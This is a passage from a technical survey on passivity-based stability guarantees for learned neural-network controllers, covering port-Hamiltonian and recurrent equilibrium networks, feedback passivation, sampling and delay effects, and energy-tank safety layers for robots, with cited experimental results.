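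The 2022 paper tests one-input networks with 20 hidden neurons on the same two kinds of plant. In those tests, an ordinary network destabilised one vehicle in the platoon and made the grid oscillate. Both papers report transient costs at least 30 percent below those of optimised linear controllers. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) also deals with power grids, but uses a monotone network only for the integral term.

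These experiments show that good results in training don't guarantee stability. We can't tell from them how often ordinary networks fail, because each paper reports one ordinary architecture per plant, trained on short trajectories.

### Controllers that store energy

The networks p and r are static, and the only memory in a Neural-PI controller is the accumulated error. Furieri, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed neural network control with dependability guarantees*, give the controller a richer state ξ and a learned energy function Φ(ξ). They write it in port-Hamiltonian form, which describes a physical system through its energy and the ports at which power enters and leaves:

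ξ̇ = (J − R)∇Φ(ξ) + Ky,  c = Kᵀ∇Φ(ξ),  u = −c.

The matrix J is skew-symmetric, Jᵀ = −J, so it moves energy around inside the controller without changing the total. The matrix R is positive semidefinite and removes energy. The same K appears in both equations, which matches the controller's output to its input. The proof of passivity takes one line:

Φ̇ = ∇Φᵀ(J − R)∇Φ + ∇ΦᵀKy = −∇ΦᵀR∇Φ + cᵀy ≤ yᵀc.

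Passivity holds for every K, every skew-symmetric J and every positive semidefinite R. Free parameters can generate both J and R, because a matrix minus its transpose is skew-symmetric and a matrix times its transpose is positive semidefinite. Φ can be a neural network of any size as long as it is bounded below. Without that bound, the controller could supply unlimited energy. In the main experiment, Φ is a sum of terms log cosh(Wξ + b), which are never negative.

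Memory lets a passive controller bring the pendulum to rest upright, which no static passive network that measures only the speed can do. With a single state ξ, J = R = 0 and K = 1, the controller's state equation is ξ̇ = ω. If ξ starts at the pendulum's angle θ, it remains equal to θ, and the controller acts as a spring with energy Φ(θ). Choosing Φ(ξ) = 2 + 2 cos ξ gives u = 2 sin θ, the energy-shaping command from the earlier example. The total energy ½ω² + 3 + cos θ then has its minimum at the top, and friction brings the pendulum to rest there. Because the controller obtains the angle by integrating the speed, any error in the starting angle or the measured speed shifts the resting position.

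The theorem of Furieri and colleagues assumes that the plant is a network of port-Hamiltonian systems whose couplings neither create nor destroy power. The stored energy of the plant and the controller must also grow without bound in every direction, which keeps trajectories bounded. For the log cosh terms, this means W must not map any nonzero ξ to zero. The state then converges to the largest invariant set on which the system dissipates no energy. The designer must check for each plant whether that set contains only the target.

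A test of the design used 12 simulated robots that had to reach target positions within 5 seconds without colliding. Each robot had a mass of 1, a virtual spring towards its target and light friction, and exchanged data with only two neighbours. The comparison was an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, trained for twice as many epochs. The table gives the accumulated cost over the training period and over a period ten times as long.

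| Controller | Parameters | Trained to avoid collisions | Cost over 5 s | Cost over 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port-Hamiltonian | 1,680 | yes | 38,355 | 39,232 |
| Ordinary network | 1,944 | yes | 37,308 | 1,205,319 |
| Port-Hamiltonian | 1,680 | no | 31,446 | 31,494 |
| Ordinary network | 1,944 | no | 31,433 | 51,133 |

During the training period, the first 5 seconds, the structured network performed worse than the ordinary one in both tasks, but by at most 3 percent. After that, the ordinary network drove some robots into large, lasting oscillations, and its cost in the collision task rose by a factor of 32.

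A larger port-Hamiltonian controller, with 24,480 parameters, used different weights at each time step during training. Changing Φ over time can add energy, so Furieri and colleagues freeze the weights when the training period ends, and the stability proof applies from then on. This controller reached a loss of 34,358 over 5 seconds and 34,618 over 50. When they stopped training after 5 percent of the epochs, the robots still settled, as passivity guarantees, but there were 248 collisions. The controller had to learn to avoid these, and the number fell to two after 50 percent of the epochs and zero after 75 percent.

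### A built-in bound on the gain

Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures*, add enough damping to make the controller output strictly passive for all weights. They replace R by αI + Λ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and set

α = ε λ_max(KKᵀ),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and ε > 0 is a number the engineer chooses. Since |c|² = ∇ΦᵀKKᵀ∇Φ ≤ λ_max(KKᵀ)|∇Φ|², the damping removes energy at a rate of at least α|∇Φ|² ≥ ε|c|². Hence

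Φ̇ ≤ yᵀc − ε|c|².

The gain from y to c is at most 1/ε, by the same argument as for disturbances to the pendulum. The damping adjusts whenever training changes K, so the bound holds without any constraint on the weights.

This gives two ways to prove a loop stable. If the plant's gain is below ε, the small-gain theorem applies and the plant needn't be passive. If the plant is passive, the controller's output excess bounds the effect of measurement noise on the command. Bounding the effect of force disturbances on the plant's output still requires an output excess in the plant, because the index condition adds that excess to the controller's input index, which is zero here.

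Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate tested the controller on 64 Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of coupled units that synchronise. They set ε = 0.85 and trained over 3 seconds on four connection patterns: every oscillator connected to every other, a square grid and two random graphs. In all four, the oscillators synchronised and stayed synchronised after the training period. The experiment did not include an ordinary neural network for comparison.

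The theorem doesn't clearly cover this experiment either. It requires passivity with u as the input, but in the model, the command uᵢ multiplies the pull on oscillator i from its neighbours. The paper's storage function, half the sum of the squared angular velocities, shows passivity with the whole product as the input, but not with u itself.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The energy balance of a port-Hamiltonian controller holds in continuous time, but a computer updates its commands in steps, and these steps can create energy. Furieri and colleagues trained with the simplest stepping rule, forward Euler, at intervals of 0.05 seconds. At that interval, the rule makes the amplitude of an undamped oscillator with a frequency of 1 radian per second grow by 2.5 percent every second. Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate leave the search for a rule that preserves the gain bound to future work.

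A recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced, avoids the problem by working in discrete time from the start. At each step it computes

v = C₁ξ + D₁₁w + D₁₂y + b₁,  w = φ(v),
Eξ⁺ = Fξ + B₁w + B₂y + b₂,
c = C₂ξ + D₂₁w + D₂₂y + b₃,

where ξ⁺ is the next state. The term D₁₁w lets neurons feed one another. If D₁₁ has entries only below its diagonal, the network can compute its neurons in order, and this case includes ordinary deep networks.

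The LMI tests fix the weights and search for multipliers that make a matrix positive definite. A REN reverses this. Training produces a positive definite matrix, and the weights follow from it. For incremental passivity the matrix can be

H = [ E + Eᵀ − P, −C₁ᵀΛ, C₂ᵀ, Fᵀ ; −ΛC₁, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ, D₂₁ᵀ − ΛD₁₂, B₁ᵀ ; C₂, D₂₁ − D₁₂ᵀΛ, D₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀ, B₂ᵀ ; F, B₁, B₂, P ],

with Λ diagonal. Let X be any square matrix of the right size and set H = XᵀX + μI with a small μ > 0, which makes H positive definite. The last row of blocks gives F, B₁, B₂ and P, and the first block of the third row gives C₂. Half the diagonal of the second diagonal block gives Λ, and the entries below that diagonal give D₁₁. The remaining blocks determine C₁ and the symmetric parts of E and D₂₂. Their skew-symmetric parts are free, and so is D₁₂, which then fixes D₂₁.

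The proof compares two runs, with differences Δξ, Δw, Δy and Δc. Eliminating the last row and column of H gives

Δξᵀ(E + Eᵀ − P)Δξ − V(Δξ⁺) + 2ΔyᵀΔc − 2 Σᵢ λᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0,

where V(Δξ) = ΔξᵀEᵀP⁻¹EΔξ. The sum is non-negative by the slope bound on the activations. The first term is at most V(Δξ), because (E − P)ᵀP⁻¹(E − P) is positive semidefinite. Therefore

V(Δξ⁺) − V(Δξ) ≤ 2ΔyᵀΔc,

so the REN is incrementally passive for every X.

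Every passive discrete-time system needs the direct term D₂₂y. If D₂₂ is large enough, it also removes the requirement, found in the LMI test for κ = 0, that a neuron's output weights be a multiple of its input weights.

Most discrete-time plants lack such a term, and the controller has to make up for their small shortage at the input. For the earlier plant x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1u(k) with y = x, the storage function x²/0.18 changes by

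uy − 1.06y² + 0.056u²

at each step. The controller then needs an output index above 0.056. A REN can have this built in as well, since Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate note that RENs can satisfy a prescribed quadratic constraint whatever their weights are.

They also name two drawbacks of RENs. A REN's storage function is always quadratic, whereas Φ can have any shape that is bounded below. It is also hard to set chosen weights to zero, as limited communication requires, because each entry of XᵀX depends on many parameters. In the port-Hamiltonian form, one can set entries of K to zero directly. The two port-Hamiltonian papers don't test a REN, so this comparison is based only on the equations.

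### What the built-in guarantee costs

The gradient construction cannot represent every monotone map. The Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, so if vehicle 3's speed affects vehicle 7's command, vehicle 7's speed must affect vehicle 3's command equally strongly. With 20 vehicles, this symmetry determines 190 of the 400 partial derivatives from the others. It also rules out one-way communication. Passivity does not require the symmetry, because it depends only on the symmetric part of the Jacobian. Adding a term Ay with Aᵀ = −A to the proportional network keeps it monotone and lets it represent every linear monotone map, though not every nonlinear one.

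Cui and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate any strictly convex Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The controller uses the function's gradient, which the theorem does not cover, but a classical result in convex analysis does. If differentiable convex functions converge to a differentiable convex function, their gradients also converge, uniformly on any closed and bounded set inside the region. The controller can therefore approximate the gradient of any differentiable function in this class on such a set.

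Neither paper proves that port-Hamiltonian controllers can approximate every passive controller. They cannot, for example, respond instantly to an input, because their output depends only on the state ξ. Adding a monotone static network in parallel provides this response, and the combined controller remains passive because the power supplied to it is the sum of the powers supplied to its two parts.

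A larger loss comes from insisting on zero shortage. Suppose an engineer smooths a noisy measurement with two filters in series before applying a gain k:

ξ̇₁ = −ξ₁ + y,  ξ̇₂ = −ξ₂ + ξ₁,  c = kξ₂.

With the plant ẋ = −x + u and y = x, this loop is stable for every positive k below 8, but the controller isn't passive for any k > 0. At √3 radians per second, each filter delays the signal by 60 degrees and halves its amplitude, so the controller's output lags its input by 120 degrees and the controller supplies energy. A passive architecture therefore excludes this controller for every k > 0. However, the controller's shortage κ is k/8 and the plant's output excess ρ is 1, so every positive k below 8 satisfies the condition κ < ρ.

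An engineer can use the plant's margin by subtracting κy from the output of a passive network N. The resulting controller, N(y) − κy, has a shortage of at most κ, and every controller with such a shortage has this form. Training N freely therefore searches all the controllers that the index condition allows, except those that N's architecture can't represent. The engineer must know a lower bound on the plant's excess to do this. If the engineer knows only that the plant is passive, there is no margin to use, and the converse theorems of Khong and van der Schaft suggest that little is lost by requiring the controller to be passive.

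### Contraction in place of passivity

A designer with a good model of the plant can search a much larger class of controllers. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a REN with the Youla parameterisation, a classical description of all controllers that stabilise a given linear plant. The resulting Youla-REN starts from a base controller that already makes the loop contracting. It runs an observer, a copy of the plant model that predicts the next measurement. The REN, called Q, receives the difference ỹ between the actual and predicted measurements and adds a correction to the base controller's command. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, ỹ goes to zero.

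Q only has to be contracting and Lipschitz, and RENs have a free parameterisation for these properties too. The plant can be unstable on its own and needn't be passive. But the design needs an accurate model, a base controller and a contracting observer, whereas a passive controller needs only the plant's passivity inequality.

Barbara and colleagues prove that the structure generates every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz, and no others, if the plant is linear or if it is nonlinear and the controller can measure its full state exactly. A similar result holds for finite gain when the plant is nonlinear and the measurements are incomplete. But the loop can lose incremental stability if the plant is nonlinear, the measurements are incomplete or noisy, and unknown disturbances act on the plant.

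Their counterexample has a single state:

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + w(k),  y = x.

The plant is contracting without control, so the base controller can be zero. The observer uses the plant's equation without the unknown disturbance w, and the correction is u = Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0). Q is static and Lipschitz, so it satisfies the requirements. Although the full state is measured (y = x), the observer that Q relies on never uses the measurement to correct its predictions.

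All trajectories converge to one another without a disturbance, but they may not under a constant disturbance w = 2. If the plant starts at 0 and the observer at −1, the state settles at about −1.44. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, the state eventually cycles through about 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. The absolute value in the plant makes the prediction error depend on the predicted state and therefore on the command u, which creates an additional feedback loop through Q. In a linear plant, the error would not depend on u.

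The trajectories remain bounded all the same. Barbara and colleagues prove that after k steps the distance between two trajectories with the same inputs and disturbances is at most

Mαᵏ + γ · (largest disturbance so far), with 0 ≤ α < 1,

where M depends on the starting states. They call this property d-tube contraction, since the trajectories end up in a tube whose width depends on the disturbance. Full contraction returns if the Lipschitz constant of Q, multiplied by that of the rest of the loop, is below one. This is the small-gain condition again, and it excludes strong corrections such as the slope of 5 in the example.

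## What can be done when the plant or the network is not passive?

The comparison κ < ρ requires a plant with excess passivity, which many plants lack. An engineer can sometimes provide it with a preliminary feedback law u = α(x) + β(x)v, where v is the new input that the network commands, but the structure of some plants makes this impossible.

### Which plants can feedback make passive?

Byrnes, Isidori and Willems (1991) proved in *Passivity, feedback equivalence, and the global stabilization of minimum phase nonlinear systems* that smooth state feedback can make a plant passive if and only if it has relative degree one and is weakly minimum phase.

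The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. It is one for the pendulum with y = ω, because ω̇ contains the torque, and two if the sensor measures the angle. The other condition concerns the zero dynamics, the motion that remains inside the plant when feedback holds the output at zero. In a weakly minimum phase plant this motion is stable, but it need not decay to zero.

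Both conditions follow from the energy balance. In a passive plant h = gᵀ∇S, so if S has positive curvature at the equilibrium, ẏ contains u with a positive coefficient. If y stays at zero, then Ṡ ≤ uᵀy = 0, so the zero dynamics can't gain energy. Feedback changes neither the relative degree nor the zero dynamics, so it can't make a plant that violates either condition passive.

If both hold, suitable coordinates bring the plant into the form

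ẏ = a(y, z) + b(y, z)u,  ż = f₀(z) + p(y, z)y,

where z is the hidden part of the state and b is invertible. Let W(z) ≥ 0 be a function that never rises along ż = f₀(z). The feedback

u = b⁻¹(−a − pᵀ∇W + v)

then makes the plant passive with the storage function S = W(z) + ½|y|², because the terms that contain p cancel and leave Ṡ = ∇Wᵀf₀ + vᵀy ≤ vᵀy. The upright pendulum meets both conditions. If feedback holds its speed at zero, the angle simply stays where it is, so the energy-shaping command 2 sin θ could work.

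A plant that fails is

ż = z + y,  ẏ = u.

The plant's relative degree is one, but with y = 0 the hidden state obeys ż = z and grows without limit. The feedback u = −3y − 4z + v stabilises the plant, but under a constant nonzero v the output settles at y = −v, so the supplied power vy stays negative and the plant delivers energy forever. Every other stabilising linear feedback also gives a steady output opposite in sign to v. Taking y + 2z as the output instead solves the problem, because the zero dynamics become ż = −z and the plant meets both conditions.

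Linear plants with position sensors can have a related property, called negative imaginary, that pairs the input with the rate of change of the output. According to *Negative Imaginary State Feedback Equivalence for Systems of Relative Degree One* (2021), state feedback can give a plant this property if the plant is controllable and weakly minimum phase, has relative degree one or two, and has no zero at the origin. Negative imaginary systems have a different feedback theorem, so the condition κ < ρ doesn't apply to them.

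### Outputs, sampling, delays and actuator limits

A plant that is passive for one choice of input and output can lose passivity when different signals connect it to the network. Sensor position is a common cause. If a motor pushes one of two masses joined by a spring and the sensor measures the speed of the other, the relative degree is three, which is too high for passivity. Combining measurements can also use up the passivity margin. For small swings of the pendulum, the output ω + cθ lets the network react to the angle as well as the speed, but it lowers the output excess from 0.6 to 0.6 − c.

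Sampling has a similar cost. A computer reads the sensor every T seconds and holds its command constant in between. For a free unit mass with speed v, the kinetic energy changes over one interval by

T(uv + ½Tu²),

where v is the speed at the start of the interval. The second term is an input shortage of T/2. Zhang, Wang and Forni (2026), in *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics*, note that for robots, too, the shortage is proportional to the sampling period. A brake π(v) = kv has an output index of 1/k, so the index condition allows k < 2/T. This is the exact limit, because the sampled speed is multiplied by 1 − kT at each step. At 1,000 samples per second k can be almost 2,000, and at ten samples per second almost 20.

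A controller with its own energy function also has to be computed in steps, and forward Euler can create energy. Breiten and Karsai (2025), in *Passive feedback control for nonlinear systems*, avoid this with a discrete gradient, a vector η̄ that satisfies

Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ) = η̄ᵀ(ξ⁺ − ξ)

exactly for any two states. If a port-Hamiltonian controller uses η̄ in place of ∇Φ, both in its update and in its output, the energy balance from the continuous-time proof holds at any step size. The computer has to solve an equation for ξ⁺ at every step. In a pendulum simulation with 500 steps, the energy balance held almost to machine precision.

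Delay is more damaging because if the network's command arrives τ seconds late, a signal with period 2τ is reversed in sign, and a brake of strength k becomes a push of the same strength. The delayed brake therefore has a shortage of k, however short the delay. For a network with Lipschitz constant L and π(0) = 0, the bound on the shortage becomes L, so the passivity test reduces to a small-gain test. For the pendulum, this test requires k < 0.6 if the delay is unknown. The limit is sharp, since a delay of half a swing makes the brake push in the direction of motion.

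Actuator limits don't affect the passivity of a static network with one output, because clipping a command doesn't change its sign. With several outputs, clipping each entry separately can make the network non-passive. For example, the linear map with rows (1, 2) and (−2, 0) is passive and turns y = (1, 2) into (5, −2). With a limit of 1 on each entry, the clipped output is (1, −1), whose inner product with y is −1. Dividing the whole vector by 5 instead meets the limit and keeps the vector's direction, so the inner product stays positive.

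### Optimal controllers that supply energy

A controller from a standard design method can fail to be passive even if the plant is passive. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) method combines an optimal state feedback with an optimal state estimator. It minimises the average of a quadratic cost under random disturbances, but that cost does not limit the energy the controller supplies. Breiten, Morandin and Schulze (2020), in *Error bounds for port-Hamiltonian model and controller reduction based on system balancing*, point out that the resulting controller is in general neither passive nor stable on its own.

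The hanging pendulum gives an example. Take the cost 8θ² + u², random disturbances of intensity 8 in the equation for the angle, and measurement noise of intensity 1. For small swings, the LQG controller has the transfer function

(3.55 − 1.79s)/(s² + 3.58s + 9),

where s stands for differentiation. It stabilises the pendulum, but it supplies energy at all frequencies above about 1.8 radians per second. Its shortage is 0.54, which the friction of 0.6 just covers.

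Breiten, Morandin and Schulze restore passivity by choosing the weights differently. For a linear port-Hamiltonian plant with dissipation matrix R, they use the cost |y|² + |u|² and the disturbance covariance BBᵀ + 2R. The gain of the estimator then equals B, and the controller is passive with the storage function ½ξᵀPξ, where P solves

AᵀP + PA − PBBᵀP + CᵀC = 0.

As Breiten and colleagues acknowledge, the drawback of such choices is that the weights no longer describe the engineer's goals or the plant's noise. For the pendulum, this cost function can't penalise the angle. The controller becomes 0.57s/(s² + 2.17s + 1), which responds to changes in speed but not to a constant speed.

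Breiten and Karsai extend the construction to nonlinear plants. Their controller is passive whatever the structure of the plant, but computing it requires solving a partial differential equation over the state space, and their examples have only two states. It brought a pendulum to rest more slowly than a design using an extended Kalman filter, a standard nonlinear estimator, but brought a damped Van der Pol oscillator to rest more quickly. For linear controllers, *Fixed-Order H-Infinity Controller Design for Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2022) describes designing the controller with ordinary tools, testing it for passivity and, if it fails, computing the smallest change that makes it passive.

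### Using the other part's excess

The simplest remedy is to leave the plant and controller unchanged and use one's excess of passivity to offset the other's shortage, as in the condition κ < ρ. In *Parallel Feedforward Compensation for Output Synchronization*, Li, Lestas and Qiu (2021) prove that the sum of the plant's output index and the controller's input index is an output index for the whole loop, which can then serve as a component of a larger system.

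If the plant has a shortage of passivity, the network must supply damping to compensate. The unstable plant ẋ = x + u with y = x has ρ = −1, so it needs a network with yπ(y) ≥ νy² for some ν > 1. The network π(y) = 2 tanh(y) meets this condition near zero, where its slope is 2, but its output never exceeds 2 in magnitude. It is larger in magnitude than the plant's destabilising term x only for 0 < |x| < 1.915, and the state diverges from any initial value beyond that range. A network with bounded output can therefore stabilise such a plant only locally.

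### Linear feedback and feedforward

An engineer can also add the missing passivity by hand. The feedback u = −ky + v raises the output index by k, since

uᵀy − ρ|y|² = vᵀy − (ρ + k)|y|².

A direct path from input to output, ỹ = y + Du, raises the input index by D in the same way. It helps a stable plant that responds too slowly, such as the two smoothing filters in series from the earlier example. With a gain of 1, their input shortage is 1/8, so D = 1/8 makes the sum passive. But the network's input now includes its own current command u, so the computer has to solve for u at every step.

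Li, Lestas and Qiu replace the direct path with a stable filter, here ẋ_c = −x_c + u with ỹ = y + Ax_c. Their formula gives the weight A = 1, which is also the smallest value that works for this plant. The filter's output decays to zero when the command does, so a resting point that needs no input stays unchanged. If the plant needs a constant command to stay at rest, the filter shifts the measurement and the loop settles at a different point.

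Neither addition can make every plant passive. A mass with a position sensor has an unlimited shortage of input passivity, which no finite D can offset, because a slowly oscillating force can produce an arbitrarily large displacement opposite in phase to the force.

### Shaping the energy with an inner loop

If the controller can measure the whole state, the feedback law from the theorem of Byrnes and colleagues is available. For linear plants an LMI finds it. Gießler, Jané-Soneira and Hohmann (2026), in *Towards Optimal Passive Feedback Control of LTI Systems under LQR Performance*, look for a gain K such that u = −Kx makes the plant strictly passive from a second input d to the output. If the network's command enters through the same actuators as the inner loop, the conditions are

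ZAᵀ + AZ − WᵀBᵀ − BW ≺ 0,  Bᵀ = CZ,  Z ≻ 0,

with K = WZ⁻¹ and the storage function ½xᵀZ⁻¹x. For the failing plant ż = z + y, ẏ = u, the equation Bᵀ = CZ makes Z diagonal with some a > 0 in the top-left corner. The first matrix then has the entry 2a in that corner, and no W can change it. The LMI therefore has no solution, in agreement with the theorem.

Finding some passivating gain is a convex problem, but finding the one with the lowest control cost isn't. Gießler and colleagues show that the set of such gains can be nonconvex. They search for a good gain inside a convex polytope within that set, so the search can miss the best one.

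An inner loop depends on the model, but some model errors matter more than others. If gravity is 5 percent stronger than assumed, the command 2 sin θ still leaves a net pull towards the upright position, and the pendulum stays passive with a slightly different storage function. An error in the friction b, by contrast, changes the index ρ by the same amount. If b lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the largest safe value of ρ is 0.5.

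### Restricting the claim to a region

When no remedy works everywhere, it may still work near the equilibrium. Suppose the motor of the upright pendulum can produce a torque of only 0.5. If the engineer reserves 0.1 for the network, 0.4 remains for the inner loop, which is enough for 2 sin θ within about 11.5 degrees of upright. With φ as the angle from upright, every state with

½ω² + 1 − cos φ ≤ 0.02

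lies within that range and has a speed of at most 0.2. A passive network whose output stays below 0.1 at such speeds keeps the energy from rising, so the pendulum never leaves the set and the motor never reaches its limit. The claim covers a small region, but inside it the proof is complete.

Zakeri and Antsaklis (2019), in *Passivity and Passivity Indices of Nonlinear Systems Under Operational Limitations using Approximations*, define local passivity for a set of states and a set of inputs together, and require that no allowed input drives the state out of its set. Their example is

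ẋ = −x + x³ + (1 − x)u,  y = x − x² + (1 + ½x²)u,

which is passive for |x| ≤ 1 with the storage function 1.416x² − 0.4581x⁴. Without input it has unstable equilibria at 1 and −1, so it can't be passive on the whole line. The index itself also depends on the region. For another plant, they report an output index of 0.35 for states of norm up to 2.47. It shrinks as the radius grows and eventually becomes negative.

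### Estimating the indices of a nonlinear plant

For the pendulum the energy is known and ρ can be read off the friction term. For a general plant someone has to find a storage function. If f and h are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial V and the largest ρ such that

uᵀy − ρ|y|² − ∇Vᵀf(x, u) + Σᵢ sᵢ(x, u)gᵢ(x)

is a sum of squares of polynomials. The inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 describe the region, and the multipliers sᵢ are themselves sums of squares. Inside the region the last sum is never positive, so the other terms together can't be negative, and that is the dissipation inequality. A similar condition makes V non-negative in the region. Semidefinite programming solves the problem, but it grows quickly with the number of states and the degree of V.

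If the plant's dynamics include sines or friction curves, these terms must first be approximated by polynomials. Zakeri and Antsaklis treat the approximation error as an unknown variable with known bounds and require the inequality to hold for every value within them. If the approximation comes from Taylor's theorem, this variable multiplies a power of the state. For example, when |θ| ≤ 1, sin θ = θ − rθ³, where the unknown r lies between 0.158 and 0.167. A straightforward version needs roughly 4n³k² multipliers for n states and degree k, and enclosing the errors in ellipsoids reduces that to 2n. Bernstein polynomials, which are built from values on a grid, lead to smaller problems and need only a Lipschitz bound on the plant.

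What can be proved depends on the form of the error bound. The error of a Taylor approximation vanishes at the equilibrium, so convergence to the equilibrium can still be proved. The Bernstein approximation of the pendulum has a constant error bound of 0.04, which allows a constant extra torque of that size. With that torque, the pendulum rests 2.3 degrees from straight down. No function of the state can keep decreasing while the pendulum is at rest there, so the condition that Zakeri and Antsaklis state for stability at the origin can't hold exactly in this example. They still report a solution, presumably because the solver accepted a small violation.

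There are other signs of numerical trouble. For the plant

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −2x₂ − x₁ cos(x₁ + x₂) + u,  y = x₂,

the storage function they print is zero at the origin and about −17 at (0.5, 0). It has no minimum at the equilibrium and can't support a stability proof. The method is sound in principle, but an engineer who uses it should check the returned polynomial separately.

Constant errors also weaken the result for the whole loop, because they act like a disturbance. If the torque on the pendulum is uncertain by up to δ, the pendulum is guaranteed to lose energy only at speeds above δ/(ρ − κ). With δ = 0.04 and a margin ρ − κ of 0.1, this threshold is 0.4.

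### Enforcing passivity at run time

Instead of proving that a network is passive, one can force it to be. An energy tank is an account, kept in software, of the energy that the controller may still spend. If the computer holds the motor torques u constant while the joints turn by Δq, the motors deliver exactly uᵀΔq, and the tank level changes by

E⁺ = E − uᵀΔq.

Braking refills the energy tank up to a maximum. When the tank holds too little energy for a command u, a passivity layer replaces u with αu, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Apart from a possible excess of one step's energy, the network and the layer together can never deliver more net energy than the tank initially held, so they are passive with the tank energy E as the storage function.

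The argument doesn't use any property of the network, so it holds even while the network is still learning. If the plant has an output excess ρ, then

S(t) + E(t) ≤ S(0) + E(0) − ρ∫|y|² dτ,

so the motion has to die out eventually. But the robot may come to rest far from its target with an empty tank. The layer guarantees stability in this weak sense and leaves the task to the network.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) tested such a layer on a robot arm that has to find its way out of a maze by touch (*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*). At each step the network chooses two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre and a displacement of up to 3 centimetres in each of two directions. A lower-level controller then pulls the arm towards the chosen point like a damped spring. The network can inject energy by raising the stiffness while the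 spring is stretched. Raising it from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre at a stretch of 3 centimetres adds about 0.3 joules.

Their layer has a budget and a limit on the rate of spending. If the energy flow exceeds the limit, the layer multiplies the torques by

α = (allowed flow)/(requested flow).

If the tank would run empty, the stiffness stays at its previous value. They describe the flow limit as necessary for passivity, but the energy budget is enough for that. The limit still makes sense for safety, because 6 joules released from the tank all at once would accelerate a 3-kilogram arm from rest to 2 metres per second.

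As published, the layer doesn't quite guarantee passivity. When the tank is empty, the layer freezes the stiffness, but the network can still move the spring's attachment point, and moving that point while the spring is stretched also does work. To be passive in the strict sense, the layer would have to limit that energy too.

The policies, as trained networks are called in reinforcement learning, differed in their energy limits during training. Each policy was tested under its own training limits, with 100 runs for each of three random seeds. The policy trained without energy limits succeeded every time. The success rate was 99.3 percent with a budget of 8 joules and 91.3 percent with 4 joules. Adding a flow limit of 0.7 watts to the 8-joule budget lowered the success rate to 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between seeds. That policy broke a limit in 7 of 300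 runs, so most of its failures came from not finding the exit.

The researchers then applied the same limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts to all policies. Without the layer, the policy trained without energy limits consistently exceeded the allowed flow. With the layer, it and the two policies trained only with a budget completed nearly all runs, and the only violations were two cases of excessive force. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the policy trained without limits had completed every run when no energy limits applied. Its failures without the layer were therefore violations of the limits, not evidence that the arm was unstable.

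In this task, the layer itself reduced performance only slightly, and the losses came from training under tight limits. The policies trained with limits used less energy, though the most restricted ones were slower. Zhang, Solak and colleagues left the layer out of training because it would have corrected bad actions before they had consequences, and the network would not have learned to avoid them.

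Each policy had three attempts on a real arm. The energy-aware policies, used with the layer, succeeded in all nine of their attempts, while the policy trained without limits failed once because it pressed too hard at a turn. Three attempts per policy are too few to show whether their success rates differ.

### A passive filter as a comparison

A controller doesn't have to be a neural network to learn from data. Zhang, Wang and Forni train a linear filter that weights the most recent m velocity errors and adds an integral term:

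u(t) = Σₖ Hₖe(t − k) + TΓ Σₖ e(t − k).

The first sum runs over the last m errors and the second over all of them. The filter is passive if Γ is symmetric and positive semidefinite and the matrix

F(θ) = Σₖ (Hₖe^(−jkθ) + Hₖᵀe^(jkθ))

is positive semidefinite for every frequency θ between 0 and π. A computer can't check infinitely many frequencies, so they check a grid and demand a small margin ε at each grid point. Their proof shows how large ε must be to cover the gaps. All conditions are convex, so training finds the passive filter that fits the data best.

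A filter with 500 coefficients was tested on a real robot joint that swings a flexible wooden strip. Training used three minutes of data and took 93 seconds. The table compares the filter's tracking error in step tests, relative to the size of the target signal, with that of a conventional PID controller tuned on the same data.

| Test | PID | Passive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original strip | 0.156 | 0.092 |
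| Shorter strip, no retraining | 0.146 | 0.105 |
| Shorter strip, retrained | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| Original strip, more demanding target | 0.287 | 0.190 |

With the more demanding target, they also trained the same filter without the passivity constraints. It was unstable in most tests, with oscillations that grew until the safety limits stopped the robot. This is the most direct evidence here that the constraints matter in practice, because the two filters differ only in those constraints.

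In simulation, Zhang, Wang and Forni also added a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, to a PID controller that steers the robot's hand. They tried two limits on the network's output for each of three training sets. Adding the network increased the average error in five of the six cases, and the error was always larger than with the passive filter. The network had no passivity constraint and learned from one minute of data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a passive network would have performed. It still provides a baseline, because a passive network that can't outperform a linear filter with an equally strong guarantee would not be worth its extra complexity.

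## Can a controller and its certificate be found together for a general nonlinear plant?

An engineer can let a computer search for the controller and the storage function together, using a more flexible supply rate, instead of adding missing passivity by hand. In principle this works for a wide class of nonlinear plants, but in the studies below, a pendulum is the only nonlinear plant for which anyone certified a trained neural network.

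### Quadratic supply rates

Hill and Moylan's quadratic supply rates have the form

w(u, y) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu,

where Q and R are symmetric matrices. In this section V stands for the storage function, to keep it apart from the matrix S. Particular choices of the matrices give the properties used so far:

| Property | Q | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0 | ½I | 0 |
| Output index ρ, input index ν | −ρI | ½I | −νI |
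| Gain at most γ | −I | 0 | γ²I |
| Conic sector from a to b | −I | ½(a + b)I | −abI |

The conic sector applies the sector bound for single neurons to a whole dynamic system. Its supply rate is (y − au)ᵀ(bu − y). Setting a = −γ and b = γ gives a gain bound. Setting a = 0, dividing by b and letting b grow very large gives passivity.

Two systems with quadratic supply rates, joined in negative feedback, form a loop with finite gain if some number α > 0 satisfies

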